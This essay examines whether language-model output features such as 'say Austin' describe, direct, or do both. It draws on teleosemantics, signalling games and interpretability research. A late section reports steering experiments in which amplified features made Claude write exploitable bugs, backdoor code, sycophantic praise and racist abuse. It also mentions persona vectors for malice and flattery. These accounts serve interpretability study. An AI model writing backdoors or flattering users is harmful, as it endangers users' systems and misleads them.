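The obvious satisfaction condition for a "say Austin" instruction, meaning what has to happen for it to be carried out, is that the next token is "Austin". A weaker condition, that "Austin" becomes more likely, would almost always be met, because an active "say Austin" feature raises the logit of "Austin" unless something later cancels the increase. An instruction with that weaker content would be hard to distinguish from a plain cause. Under the stronger condition, the instruction can go unfulfilled, because the increase may be too small or the model may sample another token,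 such as "the".

### Producers and consumers

Butlin (2021), in *Directive Content*, writes that directive representations "tell the systems that consume them what to do", a definition that Ward (2026) quotes in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*. Under this definition, anyone who holds that output features are instructions has to find some part of the network that uses them.

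Millikan also requires a producer that shares a history with whatever responds to the signal. A bird's song and other birds' reactions to it spread together, because each is useful only where the other exists. Similarly, imperative sentences stay in a language because hearers comply often enough for speakers to keep using them. On this theory, a network's "say Austin" feature has directive content if training kept it because later components, guided by it, produced "Austin". Training adjusts all the layers together, so the weights that write the feature and the weights that respond to it have a shared history.

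A network's exact state on a new question may never have occurred in training, but it could still have a function under a theory that bases function on history. Millikan uses the chameleon to show how something new can have a function. Its skin mechanism has the function of matching the surroundings, so a colour pattern that no chameleon has had before still has the function of hiding the animal from predators. A new combination of active features could get its function from the trained weights in the same way.

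The consumer is harder to identify. It could be the later MLPs and attention heads, the unembedding matrix or the sampling procedure. A researcher who reads a feature from outside does not count as its consumer. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) used messages whose literal content differed from the sender's goal. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states, could detect the sender's intent several layers before that intent began to drive the output. Sometimes the intent did not affect the reply at all, although steering could make the model act on it. On a consumer-based theory, the state in those early layers does not yet direct the reply, even though a researcher can decode it, because the process that writes the reply does not yet use it.

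Millikan adds that a purely directive state is useless unless it combines with descriptive states in practical inference, the reasoning that leads from a goal and a fact to an action. The Dallas circuit can be read as such an inference, with "say a capital" as the goal, "Texas" as the fact, and "say Austin" as the conclusion. This is probably the most attractive part of the instruction view, since it gives every group in the graph a role that its label already suggests.

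But someone who favours forecasts can read the same circuit as ordinary inference about what is the case: a capital comes next, the state is Texas, so "Austin" comes next. The weights, activities and results of the inhibition experiments are the same on both accounts. The arrows in an attribution graph show that two groups of features jointly excite a third, which we would expect to see with either kind of inference.

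### Signalling games

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis proposed a way to study meaning without assuming a language. In his signalling game, a sender detects the state of the world but can only send signals. A receiver sees only the signals and chooses an act, and both players' payoffs depend on whether the act suits the state. Brian Skyrms later replaced the players' rationality with natural selection and simple learning, so the sender and receiver need not be able to think. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) describes the framework and what can count as content in it.

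Suppose the lower half of a network is the sender and the upper half is the receiver. The text mentions either Dallas or Oakland, with equal probability, and the network should answer "Austin" for Dallas and "Sacramento" for Oakland. Both halves score 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without signals, the receiver can average at most 0.5. If the sender uses one signal for Dallas and another for Oakland, and the receiver answers accordingly, both score 1 every time. Neither half can raise its score by changing its rule alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

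The Dallas signal then correlates perfectly with both a state (the text mentions Dallas) and an act (answering "Austin"), so it could mean either "this is about Dallas" or "say Austin". *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) describes the meanings that evolve in standard signalling games as hybrids of assertions and directives, and credits Lewis with noticing the problem earlier.

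Lewis suggested that a signal is imperative if the sender deliberates about what should happen and the receiver simply does it, and indicative if the receiver has to deliberate about what to do. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary explanations of indicatives and imperatives*, extended this to simple systems by counting as deliberation any mechanism that processes information and produces an output. He treats the difference as one of degree, with imperatives leading more directly to behaviour and indicatives relating more directly to the state of the world. Kevin Zollman studied the same problem in 2011, also with simple signalling games. In its simplest form, the test for an imperative is whether the receiver always responds to the signal in the same way.

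The test gives sensible results for the Dallas prompt. The effect of "Texas" depends on which other features are active, so it is indicative. It leads to "Austin" if the question is about the capital and to "Houston" if the question is about the largest city. "Say Austin" is imperative because it pushes toward "Austin" whatever the question is. "Say a capital" is less imperative than its name suggests, because its effect depends on which state the other features pick out.

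Whether a feature's effect counts as imperative depends on which part of the model is treated as the receiver. The unembedding matrix is fixed and treats every feature the same way on every occasion, so it does not distinguish the direct push that the "Texas" group gives "Austin" from the push of "say Austin". If the matrix is the receiver, the direct effect of every feature is imperative, including features that nobody calls output features. Almost nothing is imperative if the later layers are the receiver, because those layers combine whatever reaches them. They also have more information available than Lewis's receiver does, since the residual stream carries information about the text itself.

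Even the last step doesn't respond to a push in a uniform way. The push of 2 that takes "Austin" from 10 per cent to 45 takes it from 0.1 per cent to only about 0.7. The logit moves by the same amount in both cases, and the token drawn will usually be different. Huttegger's version can absorb this, because it makes directness a matter of degree, and late say-X features are closer to the direct end than almost anything else in the network. (Ward, by contrast, takes a state that always prompts the same behaviour to need no content at all.)

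### One effect in unrelated contexts

The instruction view is most natural when a feature is active in contexts that have little in common. For example, a feature might promote "Austin" after the question about Dallas, in the middle of a postal address, and before the word "Powers" in a film review. A description of these contexts would have to be a list that grows with each new context, while the instruction to say "Austin" stays the same.

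Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found something similar for whole tasks. A model given a few pairs such as "rich, poor" and "big, small" will usually continue the pattern when it gets "up". Todd and colleagues traced this ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, called in-context learning, to a small number of attention heads whose output carries a compact vector specific to the task. When they inserted the vector into the model's processing of an unrelated text with no examples, the model still carried out the task. With the antonym vector, for example, "common" leads to "rare". The vectors often contain information about the range of possible outputs, but that information alone was not enough to rebuild them, so a function vector is more than a list of words to promote. To some extent, adding vectors together also produced vectors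 for more complex tasks.

An inserted state can have its usual effects even when it is false, because the rest of the network processes it as if it were accurate. The "California" features are about as descriptive as any in the network, and they still worked when Lindsey and colleagues moved them into the Dallas prompt. So the fact that the antonym vector works in a text that contains nothing for it to describe doesn't show that it means "give the opposite".

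The uniform effect is good evidence against the context reading, which says that the feature describes what the text is like. But it isn't evidence against the forecast reading, because "'Austin' comes next" is as short as "say 'Austin'" and applies in the same contexts.

### Counting bits

Huttegger's test concerns how the receiver works. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, distinguishes it from an approach based on the information that messages carry. Martínez and Klein (2016), in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, used a signalling game to model pain as a signal inside a single organism. A verdict like theirs depends on comparing how much information a signal carries about the states that produce it with how much it carries about the acts that follow. The signal is predominantly imperative if it carries a good deal more information about the acts.

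The standard measure is mutual information. For a feature $F$, which is on or off, and some other variable $X$, it is

$$I(F;X) = \sum_{f,x} p(f,x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(f,x)}{p(f)\,p(x)}$$

The sum runs over every combination of values. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If $F$ and $X$ are independent, every fraction is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the feature carries no information about $X$.

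In an invented example, a text is about geography, music, film or property, each with probability 1/4. A feature is on in half the contexts within each topic, and the next token is "Austin" exactly when the feature is on. Each combination of topic and feature state has probability 1/8, the product of 1/4 and 1/2, so the feature carries 0 bits about the topic. The feature is either on with "Austin" next or off with another token next. Each of these combinations has probability 1/2, twice the 1/4 it would have if the two were independent, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1. The feature therefore carries 1 bit about the next token and looks like a pure instruction.

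If we instead divide the same contexts by whether "Austin" is apt, and the feature is on in exactly those where it is, the calculation is the same for the context as for the token. The feature carries 1 bit of information about each, so it is no longer predominantly imperative, even though the network has not changed.

| How the contexts are divided | Bits about the context | Bits about the token if "Austin" always follows | Bits about the token if "Austin" follows 80% of the time |
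|---|---|---|---|
| By topic | 0 | 1 | 0.61 |
| By whether "Austin" is apt | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Every text counted separately | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |

The last column allows for sampling. If "Austin" follows in only 80 per cent of the contexts where the feature is on, and never where it is off, the feature carries about 0.61 bits about the token. This still favours reading the feature as an instruction when the contexts are divided by topic, but when they are divided by aptness, the feature now carries more information about the context than about the token.

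The result in the last row holds for every feature. The text so far determines whether a feature is on, so if each text counts as a separate state, the feature's information about the text equals its entropy $H(F)$. That is the most information it could carry about anything, including the next token. So under this finest division, no feature in a language model is predominantly imperative. A feature can be predominantly imperative only when texts are grouped together, and whether it is depends on the grouping.

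It is fair to object to grouping situations by topic, since the feature obviously doesn't track topics, but grouping them by aptness has the opposite fault. It sorts situations by which act suits them, so any feature that reliably produces suitable acts will carry as much information about the situations as about the acts. Birch acknowledges in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that picking out the relevant states is hard outside simple models. Researchers studying vervet monkeys can at least start with eagles, leopards and snakes, but there is no comparable list for a language model's contexts.

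Real components may also score high on both counts. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that the combined output of a set of attention heads, which it calls goal heads, encodes rich information about the context and the model's immediate next actions.

A second problem with defining instructions by the information a feature carries is that they could never be disobeyed. Skyrms represents a signal's informational content as a list of numbers, $\log_2\big(P(S\mid M)/P(S)\big)$ for each state $S$ given the signal $M$. The signal has propositional content, the kind a sentence has, when it lowers the probability of some state to zero. Birch shows that such content could never be false, since a signal that rules out a state is by definition never sent in that state. The same argument applies to acts. If "say Austin" rules out every other token, no other token ever follows, so the instruction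 cannot fail. If "Austin" follows only 80 per cent of the time, the feature rules nothing out, so on this account there is no definite instruction to disobey.

Birch's own solution uses the information a signal would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, where each state has its own signal. It isn't clear what that equilibrium would be for a trained network. Shea and colleagues keep informational content but add functional content, which depends on what sustains a signal's use. A vervet's snake call gets its content from the occasions when running for the trees was useful because there was a snake, even if most calls are false alarms. Their definition covers only states of the world, but Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* also recognises directive representations, which are, roughly, states whose success depends on the outcome they bring about.

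Functional accounts allow for instructions that fail, but on these accounts, whether an output feature is an instruction depends on how the model was trained. In pretraining, raising the probability of "Austin" is useful because "Austin" comes next in the text whatever the model predicts. In training on scored replies, it is useful because it gets "Austin" into the reply. The instruction view is therefore much more plausible for the features of a post-trained model, or at least for those that reward training has shaped.

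### Orders and ratings

Another rival view, based on reward rather than text prediction, is that an output feature that guides the choice of a word might only represent the word as a good one. Butlin points out that nobody has settled what makes a state an instruction to perform an action rather than a description of the action as having a certain value. He thinks the reasons for the more permissive default answer, which he calls the Liberal View, are less conclusive than they seem, and he finds much to support a Strict View.

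The mathematics of post-training gives this some support. Developers commonly reward high-scoring replies while penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. For replies of a single token, the best compromise is

$$p^*_t = \frac{p^0_t\, e^{r_t/\beta}}{\sum_s p^0_s\, e^{r_s/\beta}}$$

Here $p^0_t$ is the earlier probability of token $t$, $r_t$ is its score, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Training multiplies the ratio of the probability of "Austin" to that of "Houston" by $e^{(r_A - r_H)/\beta}$. If "Austin" scores 1, "Houston" scores 0 and $\beta$ is 0.5, training should add 2 to the difference between their logits. This increase corresponds to the difference between the scores, and it would be the wrong size if that difference were larger or smaller. A state that can be correct or incorrect in this way looks like a rating.

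Without the penalty, training keeps strengthening the better answer until it has nearly all the probability, even if it is only slightly better. The push then reflects which answer was better but not by how much, which makes it look more like an order.

Ratings are also used differently from orders, since a system compares options by their ratings but carries out an order. Softmax compares every token's logit with every other, which favours the ratings interpretation. However, a system using ratings would ordinarily pick the best option, and sampling sometimes picks a worse one. Butlin's question probably has no general answer for output features, because the penalty and the scoring differ between developers.

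### Williams on intentions

In the preprint "Intention-like representations in language models?", the philosopher Iwan Williams asks how far the directive states of language models resemble human intentions. A state can give a kind of instruction without being an intention, as a thermostat setting does. Williams considers two candidates, function vectors and output features, and compares both with five typical marks of an intention. He also discusses the argument in *Do Language Models Have Intentions?* on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast.

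| Mark | What it involves | How the candidates do |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state works to make the world fit its content | Some evidence, with complications about function |
| Distality | It can concern the next moment or next summer | Fairly strong, though the upper limit is unclear |
| Abstraction | It can fix every detail or leave most of them open | Fairly strong, with the same doubt |
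| Commitment | It settles on one option and resists reconsideration | The weakest |
| Planning | It calls for means to its end and rules out conflicting intentions | Fairly strong for output features |

Williams concludes that the candidates resemble intentions in some respects but not others, and that there may be no clear yes or no answer to whether language models have intentions. His evidence for planning comes mostly from features for a rhyming word that are active well before the model reaches it.

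Williams sees the clearest difference in commitment. A rational person may want both to have lunch with a friend and to be out of town that day, but doesn't intend both. In the rhyming case, features for several possible last words were active at once, and all of them appeared to influence the line. The sampler then drew one ending, and might have drawn another on a different run. He suspects that this is generally true of networks that always have many features active in parallel, and that biasing the output may be good enough for their tasks.

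The sampling half of this argument seems weaker than the other half. A developer can replace random sampling with a rule that always takes the most probable token. The poem then ends the same way every time, though the network and its features have not changed. If that is enough for commitment, then commitment is a property of the network and sampler together, and its absence is little evidence about the features. Even random sampling often makes little difference. Asvin G. and Lindsey's entropy figures imply that the post-trained Llama, continuing its own replies, typically gave one token at least 98 per cent of the probability. The parallel activity of incompatible candidates is harder to dismiss, since it occurs inside the network whatever the sampler does. Williams leaves open the possibility that researchers will find a further state that settles the matter.

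Williams also qualifies the first mark, since whether a model meets it depends on what a function is. If a function is only a causal role, both candidates have directive functions. If it is what a state was selected for, as on Millikan's theory, a model that has only learned to predict other people's text may have no directive functions, since its ability to produce a word could be a side effect of its ability to predict one. He suggests that, on this second view, some language models may have directive functions in the full sense while others don't.

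The other qualification concerns when the feature is active. While a model processes a long prompt, it computes probabilities at every position, but the software uses only those at the last one. A "say Austin" feature that is active in the middle of the prompt therefore doesn't produce a token. At most it shapes internal states that later positions draw on, and Williams thinks its role there may be descriptive. If so, the same feature would describe at one position and direct at another. A defender could say that the feature is an instruction in both places but goes unused in the prompt. However, the text there already has its next word, so an instruction would have nothing to determine.

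Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reject the method behind such comparisons. They argue that attempts to match feature directions and circuits with beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile to give the answers people want from them, and that interpretability needs to start from behaviour. Much of this criticism doesn't undermine Williams's verdict, because he claims resemblance only in particular respects. But he relies on a few case studies, and the Dallas and rhyming examples are published successes of a method that often gives no clear result.

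An instruction doesn't have to be an intention. *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action* argues that some of the representations that control bodily movement coordinate actions by representing outcomes, as intentions do, but can't serve as premises or conclusions in practical reasoning. For example, reaching for a cup involves representations of grasping that we don't use in reasoning. An output feature could be directive in this more limited way without involving any commitment.

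### Which instruction?

If the "say Austin" features have directive content, it could be any of at least three instructions to the network: produce the token "Austin", name the capital of Texas, or answer the question correctly. After the Dallas prompt, the same word satisfies all three.

In other cases, producing "Austin" as the next token, naming the capital of Texas and answering correctly do not all happen together. If the model writes "the city of Austin", the next token is "the" rather than "Austin", but the model still names the capital and answers correctly. If researchers force the features on after a question about Oakland and the model writes "Austin", it produces the token and names the capital of Texas but answers incorrectly. If the model is asked for the first name of the actor who played Elvis Presley in the 2022 film *Elvis* and writes "Austin", it produces the token and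 answers correctly without naming a capital.

Training doesn't clearly favor one of the three instructions. Pretraining rewards exact tokens in exact positions, which favors the narrowest. Reward training scores whole replies, and "the city of Austin" may score as well as "Austin", which favors the broader ones. But a good score depends on nearly every feature that was active, so if contributing to a correct answer were enough to determine a feature's meaning, nearly every feature would mean "answer correctly".

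Ward requires a directive representation to make a specific causal contribution, meaning roughly that small changes in the state bring about correspondingly small changes in the outcome. Parts of the cerebellum that keep the body balanced are necessary for throwing a ball, but changing their activity doesn't select one throw over another, so they don't represent "throw ball". Similarly, replacing "say Austin" with "say Sacramento" changes which capital the model names but not whether it is trying to answer correctly, so "answer correctly" is not the content of either group of features.

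"Name a capital" looks like the wrong content too, because the "say a capital" group already carries that instruction. Function vectors may carry still more general instructions, such as "give the capital of this country". If a network has separate states for the task, the type of answer and the word, we need not attribute all three contents to the state for the word. Ward's account allows for this, since directive representations can aim at outcomes at very different levels of abstraction.

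The remaining content is the word, and even that isn't quite settled. The "say 'philosophy'" feature from Qwen promotes its word in several spellings and two languages, so "produce this token" is too narrow a description of its content. The content might be to write some word for philosophy, with other features determining the language and spelling. Experiments could partly settle whether "say Austin" concerns a city or a string of letters. If the same features are active before "Austin" as a first name, they don't specify the city.

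A feature that becomes active several words before its word appears, as in the rhyming case, can't be an instruction about the next token, because the network would then fail to follow it at every step until the end of the line.

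## The view that one feature can describe and direct at once

The forecast view and the instruction view differ on which kind of content the "say Austin" features have, but both assume they have only one kind. Millikan thinks many representations describe and direct at once. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that has a head at each end. If output features are like this, there may be good evidence both that they forecast and that they instruct, and evidence for one would not count against the other.

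### The hen's call

Millikan's simplest example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. Chicks that hear it come and eat, and because this keeps them alive, natural selection has preserved both the call and the response. The call's function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it has directive content, roughly "come here and eat". But the chicks only benefit if there is food where the hen is calling, so it also has descriptive content, roughly "there is food here". The call can be false even though the chicks obey it, as when they come running to bare ground, or true even though they disobey it, as when they stay put while she calls over a heap of grain.

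Millikan assumes that a hen's food call leads a chick straight to running, without the chick first forming the belief that there is food over there, consulting its desire to eat, and concluding that it should go. Where the hen found food determines where the chick runs. The honeybee's dance similarly converts the location of nectar into a direction of flight. There is evidence that a bee watching the dance first marks the nectar on an inner map. Millikan argues that if the bee only ever uses the mark to fly to it, the mark is a pushmi-pullyu representation too.

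Millikan suspects that human intentions also belong here. Someone who intends to go to Leeds on Friday needs an inner state that gets them onto the train, and also has to allow for the trip when a friend suggests lunch that day. Evolving two states for these jobs would have wasted space in the brain, so she thinks a single one probably does both. Unlike the hen's call, which has one content about food and another about where to go, an intention describes and directs the same thing, which here is the trip to Leeds.

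"Say Austin" could follow either pattern. If it is like the hen's call, its descriptive content is that the text calls for the capital of Texas, and its directive content is to produce "Austin". If it is like an intention, both contents concern the next token. The pure forecast view has trouble explaining how a feature can forecast a word that it helps to produce. The intention pattern has an advantage here, because intentions regularly cause what they represent and people still rely on them as guides to the future.

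### Whether anything uses one half alone

A pushmi-pullyu representation describes and directs at once, but its user can't reason with the description and the instruction separately, as they could with a conjunction. Someone who reads a note saying "There's milk, and please buy bread" can use the information about the milk and ignore the request. A chick that hears the hen's food call can't take the information that there is food and use it to work out, say, that the hen has left the nest.

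Sinclair (2012), in *Metaethics, Teleosemantics and the Function of Moral Judgements*, compares pushmi-pullyu representations with "besires", which some philosophers have proposed as states of adult humans that are both beliefs and desires. Sceptics about besires say that the belief and the desire are always separable, because we can imagine someone having the belief without the desire. Sinclair accepts that we can imagine this but doubts that it matters. For the hen's call, the relevant test is whether the animal's actual cognitive mechanisms can separate the contents in its thinking, and they can't.

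Millikan thinks states that describe and direct at once are more primitive than states that do only one. Storing a fact with no immediate use, or a goal one doesn't yet know how to pursue, requires a system that can later combine facts with goals by inference. A language model seems to combine separate states, as when "Texas" and "say a capital" jointly lead to "say Austin", so it doesn't need states that do both the way a chick does. It might still have some, as Millikan thinks people do.

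But her human examples make the test harder to state. A university catalogue announces that "Professors will hold office hours every day during registration week". Students learn when they can find their professors, and professors learn what they are to do. Millikan counts the sentence as a pushmi-pullyu representation, although the students use only its descriptive side. Intentions raise the same problem, because someone who intends to travel on Friday can use that intention purely as information when turning down lunch that day. A stricter philosopher could say that any system able to extract the fact and reason from it has a conjunction rather than a pushmi-pullyu representation. On that reading, intentions are not pushmi-pullyu representations, which belong mainly to simple organisms.

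In a network, the question is whether any later component uses a feature's descriptive content without its directive content. One feature passes another a single number, the strength of the arrow between them in an attribution graph, and nothing in that number marks it as a fact or an order. Any difference has to lie in what the later component does with it.

Researchers could test this view by cancelling a feature's contribution to one later component at a time. Suppose the "say Austin" feature feeds a component that helps the model write a correct sentence about Texas afterwards but does nothing to make "Austin" more likely. The network would then be using the information without following the instruction. If every component that responds to the feature does so by making "Austin" more likely, nothing uses the description alone. But that result would also fit a feature that is purely an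 instruction, or one that has no content and merely causes the word. The test can therefore count against the view that the feature's content describes and directs inseparably, at least on the strict reading, but it can't establish that view.

The only effect of "say Austin" that Lindsey and colleagues describe in the Dallas circuit is on the output. This is weak evidence that the feature has no descriptive use, since they removed minor connections from the graph and looked at a prompt that ends just before the answer. A descriptive use might only become visible several words later.

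### Artiga's argument that every representation would be double

In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (2014), the philosopher Marc Artiga argued that Millikan's idea implies too much. His target is teleosemantics, as philosophers call function-based theories of content like Millikan's. He illustrates the theory with beavers, which slap the water with their tails when danger approaches so that other beavers can hide. His argument, slightly simplified, has four steps.

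1. A representation stands between a producer and a consumer. The producer's function is to help the consumer by making the representation when a certain condition holds, and the consumer's function is to bring about some effect.
2. That condition explains why the consumer's response succeeded in the past, so the representation describes it. The slap means that there is danger.
3. The representation is supposed to lead the consumer to produce the effect. According to the pushmi-pullyu account, this is enough to make it an instruction to produce the effect. The slap means "hide".
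4. Every representation therefore both describes and directs, and must do so, because this follows from the definition of a representation.

Artiga thinks that Millikan and her followers can't accept that no state is purely descriptive or purely directive, since they hold that some human beliefs are purely descriptive and some desires purely directive. Accepting it would also remove what he considers the main attraction of the pushmi-pullyu account, which is that it explains how purely directive states arose, through a gradual separation of the descriptive and directive sides. If that separation never happened, a simpler theory on which basic signals only describe would do as well.

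One objection is that only some representations have a fixed effect. The belief that there is an umbrella in the closet can lead someone to fetch it, to conclude that a friend has returned it, or to do nothing, so it directs no particular act. Artiga responds by imagining beavers that react to a slap in different ways. Some hide, some run, some attack the predator and some guard the burrow. Under teleosemantics, the slap can still mean danger, because danger is the condition under which all these responses were useful. But that interpretation requires specifying which responses count, and Artiga argues that this set of responses is then an effect that the slap is supposed to produce. He adds that anyone who wants to exempt complex representations must find an objective property that makes their content different, which is difficult for theorists who see a continuum from chemical signals to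 human thought.

Millikan has replied that the argument misunderstands her position and leaves out features of her theory that block it. Her 1995 definition suggests one gap, since it requires a directive representation to guide its users, as a blueprint guides a builder, and not just to have a set of useful effects. The imaginary slap leads to hiding, running, attacking and guarding, but it doesn't guide a beaver toward any of them in particular, and the same slap would have been right for each. Step 3 omits the guidance requirement, and the conclusion doesn't follow without step 3. The argument also fails under Ward's condition that a directive state must make a specific contribution to the outcome.

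One could also concede the conflict and fault the theory of content. Biologists need to explain how organisms that don't make inferences fit their behaviour to their surroundings, and a two-sided state explains this whichever theory of content is correct. If teleosemantics can't accommodate such states without multiplying them, that may be a reason to revise teleosemantics. The problem with this reply is that a state never used in inference begins to look like a borderline case of representation, or even a mere link between stimulus and response.

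### Why every feature has two sides

A version of Artiga's argument applies even more easily to language models. Every feature has typical causes, through its encoder, and typical effects, through its decoder, whatever its content. Training also gives it something like a function, since its effect will lower the loss in some passages. If those passages determined what a feature describes and its effect determined what it instructs, every useful feature would be a pushmi-pullyu representation, including "Texas", whose direct effect slightly promotes "Austin".

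Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, express the two-sided picture in a phrase. They write that features are "representations, retrospectively, and actions, prospectively". Their purpose was practical. An ordinary sparse autoencoder treats two reconstruction errors of the same size as equally bad. But when they disturbed the activity of GPT-2 by a given amount, the effect on the model's predictions varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the direction of the disturbance. They therefore built a version that takes account of effects when it decides which features to keep for a given token. It ranks features by

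$$\text{score}_i = z_i\left(1 + \beta\,\left|\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} L\right|\right)$$

and sets all but the top $k$ to zero. Here $z_i$ is the feature's initial activity, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder direction, $L$ is the prediction loss, and $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} L$ is the direction in which a small change to the model's state would raise the loss fastest. The product $\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} L$ estimates how much the loss would change per unit of the feature. Olmo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 100,000. A feature with activity 3 and a product of 0.00001 then scores 6, while a feature with activity 1 and a product of 0.0001 scores 11, so the quieter but more influential feature ranks higher.

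To test the result, they steered GPT-2 small with individual features and measured how much this raised the probability of the tokens that each feature's output direction favours according to the logit lens. The average increase was more than five times as large as for features from a comparable autoencoder that ignores effects, and less probability went to unrelated tokens. The strongest features in the two sets were about equally strong, but the average was higher in the new set because it contained fewer features that had no effect on their own tokens.

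This is useful engineering, but it doesn't show that features have two contents. Olmo and colleagues assume that features have a dual nature, and in their experiments "action" means only an effect on the output. They also compare a feature's effect with the direction of its own decoder, which doesn't test whether the effect is related to what activates the feature. And because the score uses the absolute value of the product, it favours features that make the predictions worse as much as features that make them better. A theory that ties content to function requires knowing which features help, and how.

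Another difficulty is that how much a model's features appear to both describe and direct depends partly on the autoencoder used to extract them. The two autoencoders were trained on the same model at the same layer, but one found more features with strong effects on the output.

### Features for bugs, backdoors and flattery

It is more plausible that a feature both describes and directs when the description fits the directive, as "there is food here" fits "come and eat". The best-known candidates come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activity halfway through the network, the largest with about 34 million features, and looked at the passages on which each feature was most active. They then steered the model with selected features,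 often setting them to several times their highest observed value.

| Feature | What activates it | What the model did when researchers amplified it |
|---|---|---|
| Code error | Bugs in Python, C and Scheme, but not spelling mistakes in English prose | Produced an error message for correct code |
| Unsafe code | Security vulnerabilities, and pictures of people getting round security measures | Wrote a program with a memory bug of a kind that attackers can exploit |
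| Backdoor | Discussions of backdoors, and pictures of hidden cameras | Wrote a program that opens a hidden connection to the computer |
| Sycophantic praise | Lavish compliments, such as a courtier's to a ruler | Gushed over a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Inner conflict | People torn between two options | Revealed a word that it would otherwise have claimed to forget |

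The code error feature looks most like the hen's call, because a bug activates it but its effect is an error message. That effect changed with the prompt, however. When the researchers set the feature to a strongly negative value on code that contained a bug, the model predicted the output the code would have had without the bug. When they also added the symbol that begins a new line of Python input, the model rewrote the code correctly. Templeton and colleagues warn that this last result is sensitive to the details of the prompt. If it holds up, the same state leads to different behaviour depending on what the model is doing, as a belief does. The description "this code has a bug" explains all three results, while an instruction to print an error message explains only some.

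Reading the feature as a description also explains the backdoor result better. The model's program had helpful comments and variable names like "socket_backdoor". Someone trying to hide a backdoor would hardly label it, but someone writing a tutorial on backdoors might well. The feature is active on discussions of backdoors, and the model seems to have continued as though it were writing one.

Flattery is harder to assess because the model's output is itself an instance of what the feature detects. Some cells in the premotor cortex of monkeys have the same profile. They are active both when a monkey is about to pick up a small piece of food with its fingers and when it sees another monkey do so. Millikan speculates that similar mechanisms allow infants to imitate faces, with one state that both pictures what someone else is doing and directs the infant to do the same. She also cites evidence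 that people imagine an action using part of the brain area they use to perform it, while inhibiting the normal route to the muscles. A flattery feature could work like this, with the same state active whether the model is processing someone else's compliments or writing its own. While the model processes the prompt, the software ignores its predictions, which has roughly the same effect as the inhibition.

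But a language model acts only by writing text, so it will often write what it represents even when the representation is purely descriptive. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a sentence in which John says that he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". One of the two features that did most to make "sad" more likely than "happy" was a sadness feature, which is active on passages about grief and crying. We need not suppose that this feature directs anyone to be sad, or even to write the word. The model was completing a report about John, and an accurate report contains the word. Similarly, a feature with the content "this passage is full of flattery" would lead a good predictor to write more flattery, since such passages usually go on as they began.

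A single descriptive content therefore explains everything that the flattery feature did. A second, directive content is justified only if it explains something that the first doesn't. We could look for this in a task where the description and the instruction would lead the model to do different things, such as grading a courtier's speech for sincerity. If the flattery feature only describes, it should help the model notice the flattery and mark the speech down. If it also directs, and is an undivided state like the hen's call, it should do this and also make the model's own comments more flattering. Templeton and colleagues amplified features and observed what the model wrote, which doesn't separate these possibilities.

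One of their experiments comes close to showing a feature that does both. When they raised a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its highest observed value, the model alternated between writing racist abuse and condemning itself for it. The amplified feature seems to have both produced the hate speech and helped the model recognise it. However, the model could have condemned the abuse just from reading its own earlier words, without help from the feature.

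What the inner conflict feature describes and what it directs seem only loosely related. It is active on passages about people in a dilemma, but amplifying it did not simply make the model write about dilemmas. When asked to forget a word, the model normally claims to have forgotten it, which it cannot do. With the feature amplified, it gave the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Perhaps the feature contributed to this honest answer by representing a conflict between the request and the truth, in which case it would still be a description, and a fairly sophisticated one.

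### What later work has added

Amplifying a feature to several times its natural maximum shows what it can do, which may not be what it normally does. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the main experiments of *Scaling Monosemanticity* with public autoencoders for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They could extract features and steer with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. They also point out that automatic labels for features are based on the passages that activate them, not their effects. When a label such as "sycophantic praise" also fits the feature's effect, that is a real finding, but it has to be checked for each feature and may not hold at another layer or strength.

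Ronge and colleagues also adopt Freiesleben's definition of when part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when instances of the concept occur in the input, and manipulating it must change the concept's role in the model's predictions. The flattery feature meets both conditions, at least in the published examples. But on this definition, any representation of a concept must meet them, so meeting them gives no reason to think the feature also contains an instruction to flatter.

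The more promising candidates since 2024 concern the model's own character. In 2025 Anthropic researchers published a method for finding persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activity for traits such as flattery, malice or a tendency to invent facts. The method averages the model's activity over replies that show the trait and subtracts the average over replies that don't. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and the model's position along it just before a reply helps to predict whether the reply will show the trait. Unlike the flattery feature, persona vectors are derived from the model's own replies, so they detect something about what the model is about to do. This brings them closer to Millikan's account of intentions, in which the described future and the directed action are the same. However, the researchers use the vector as a forecast,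 and it would both describe and direct for the model only if some part of the model used it that way too.

Millikan also has an account of social roles that suits this case unusually well. She proposes that people grasp "what a teacher does" or "what one does at a concert" through thoughts that describe and prescribe together. When someone becomes a teacher, a single representation of the role both describes how teachers behave and guides the person to behave that way, without a separate decision. Millikan thinks that societies depend on this. She adds that people can also reflect on a norm and separate its descriptive and prescriptive sides, so they need not always represent it in the undivided way.

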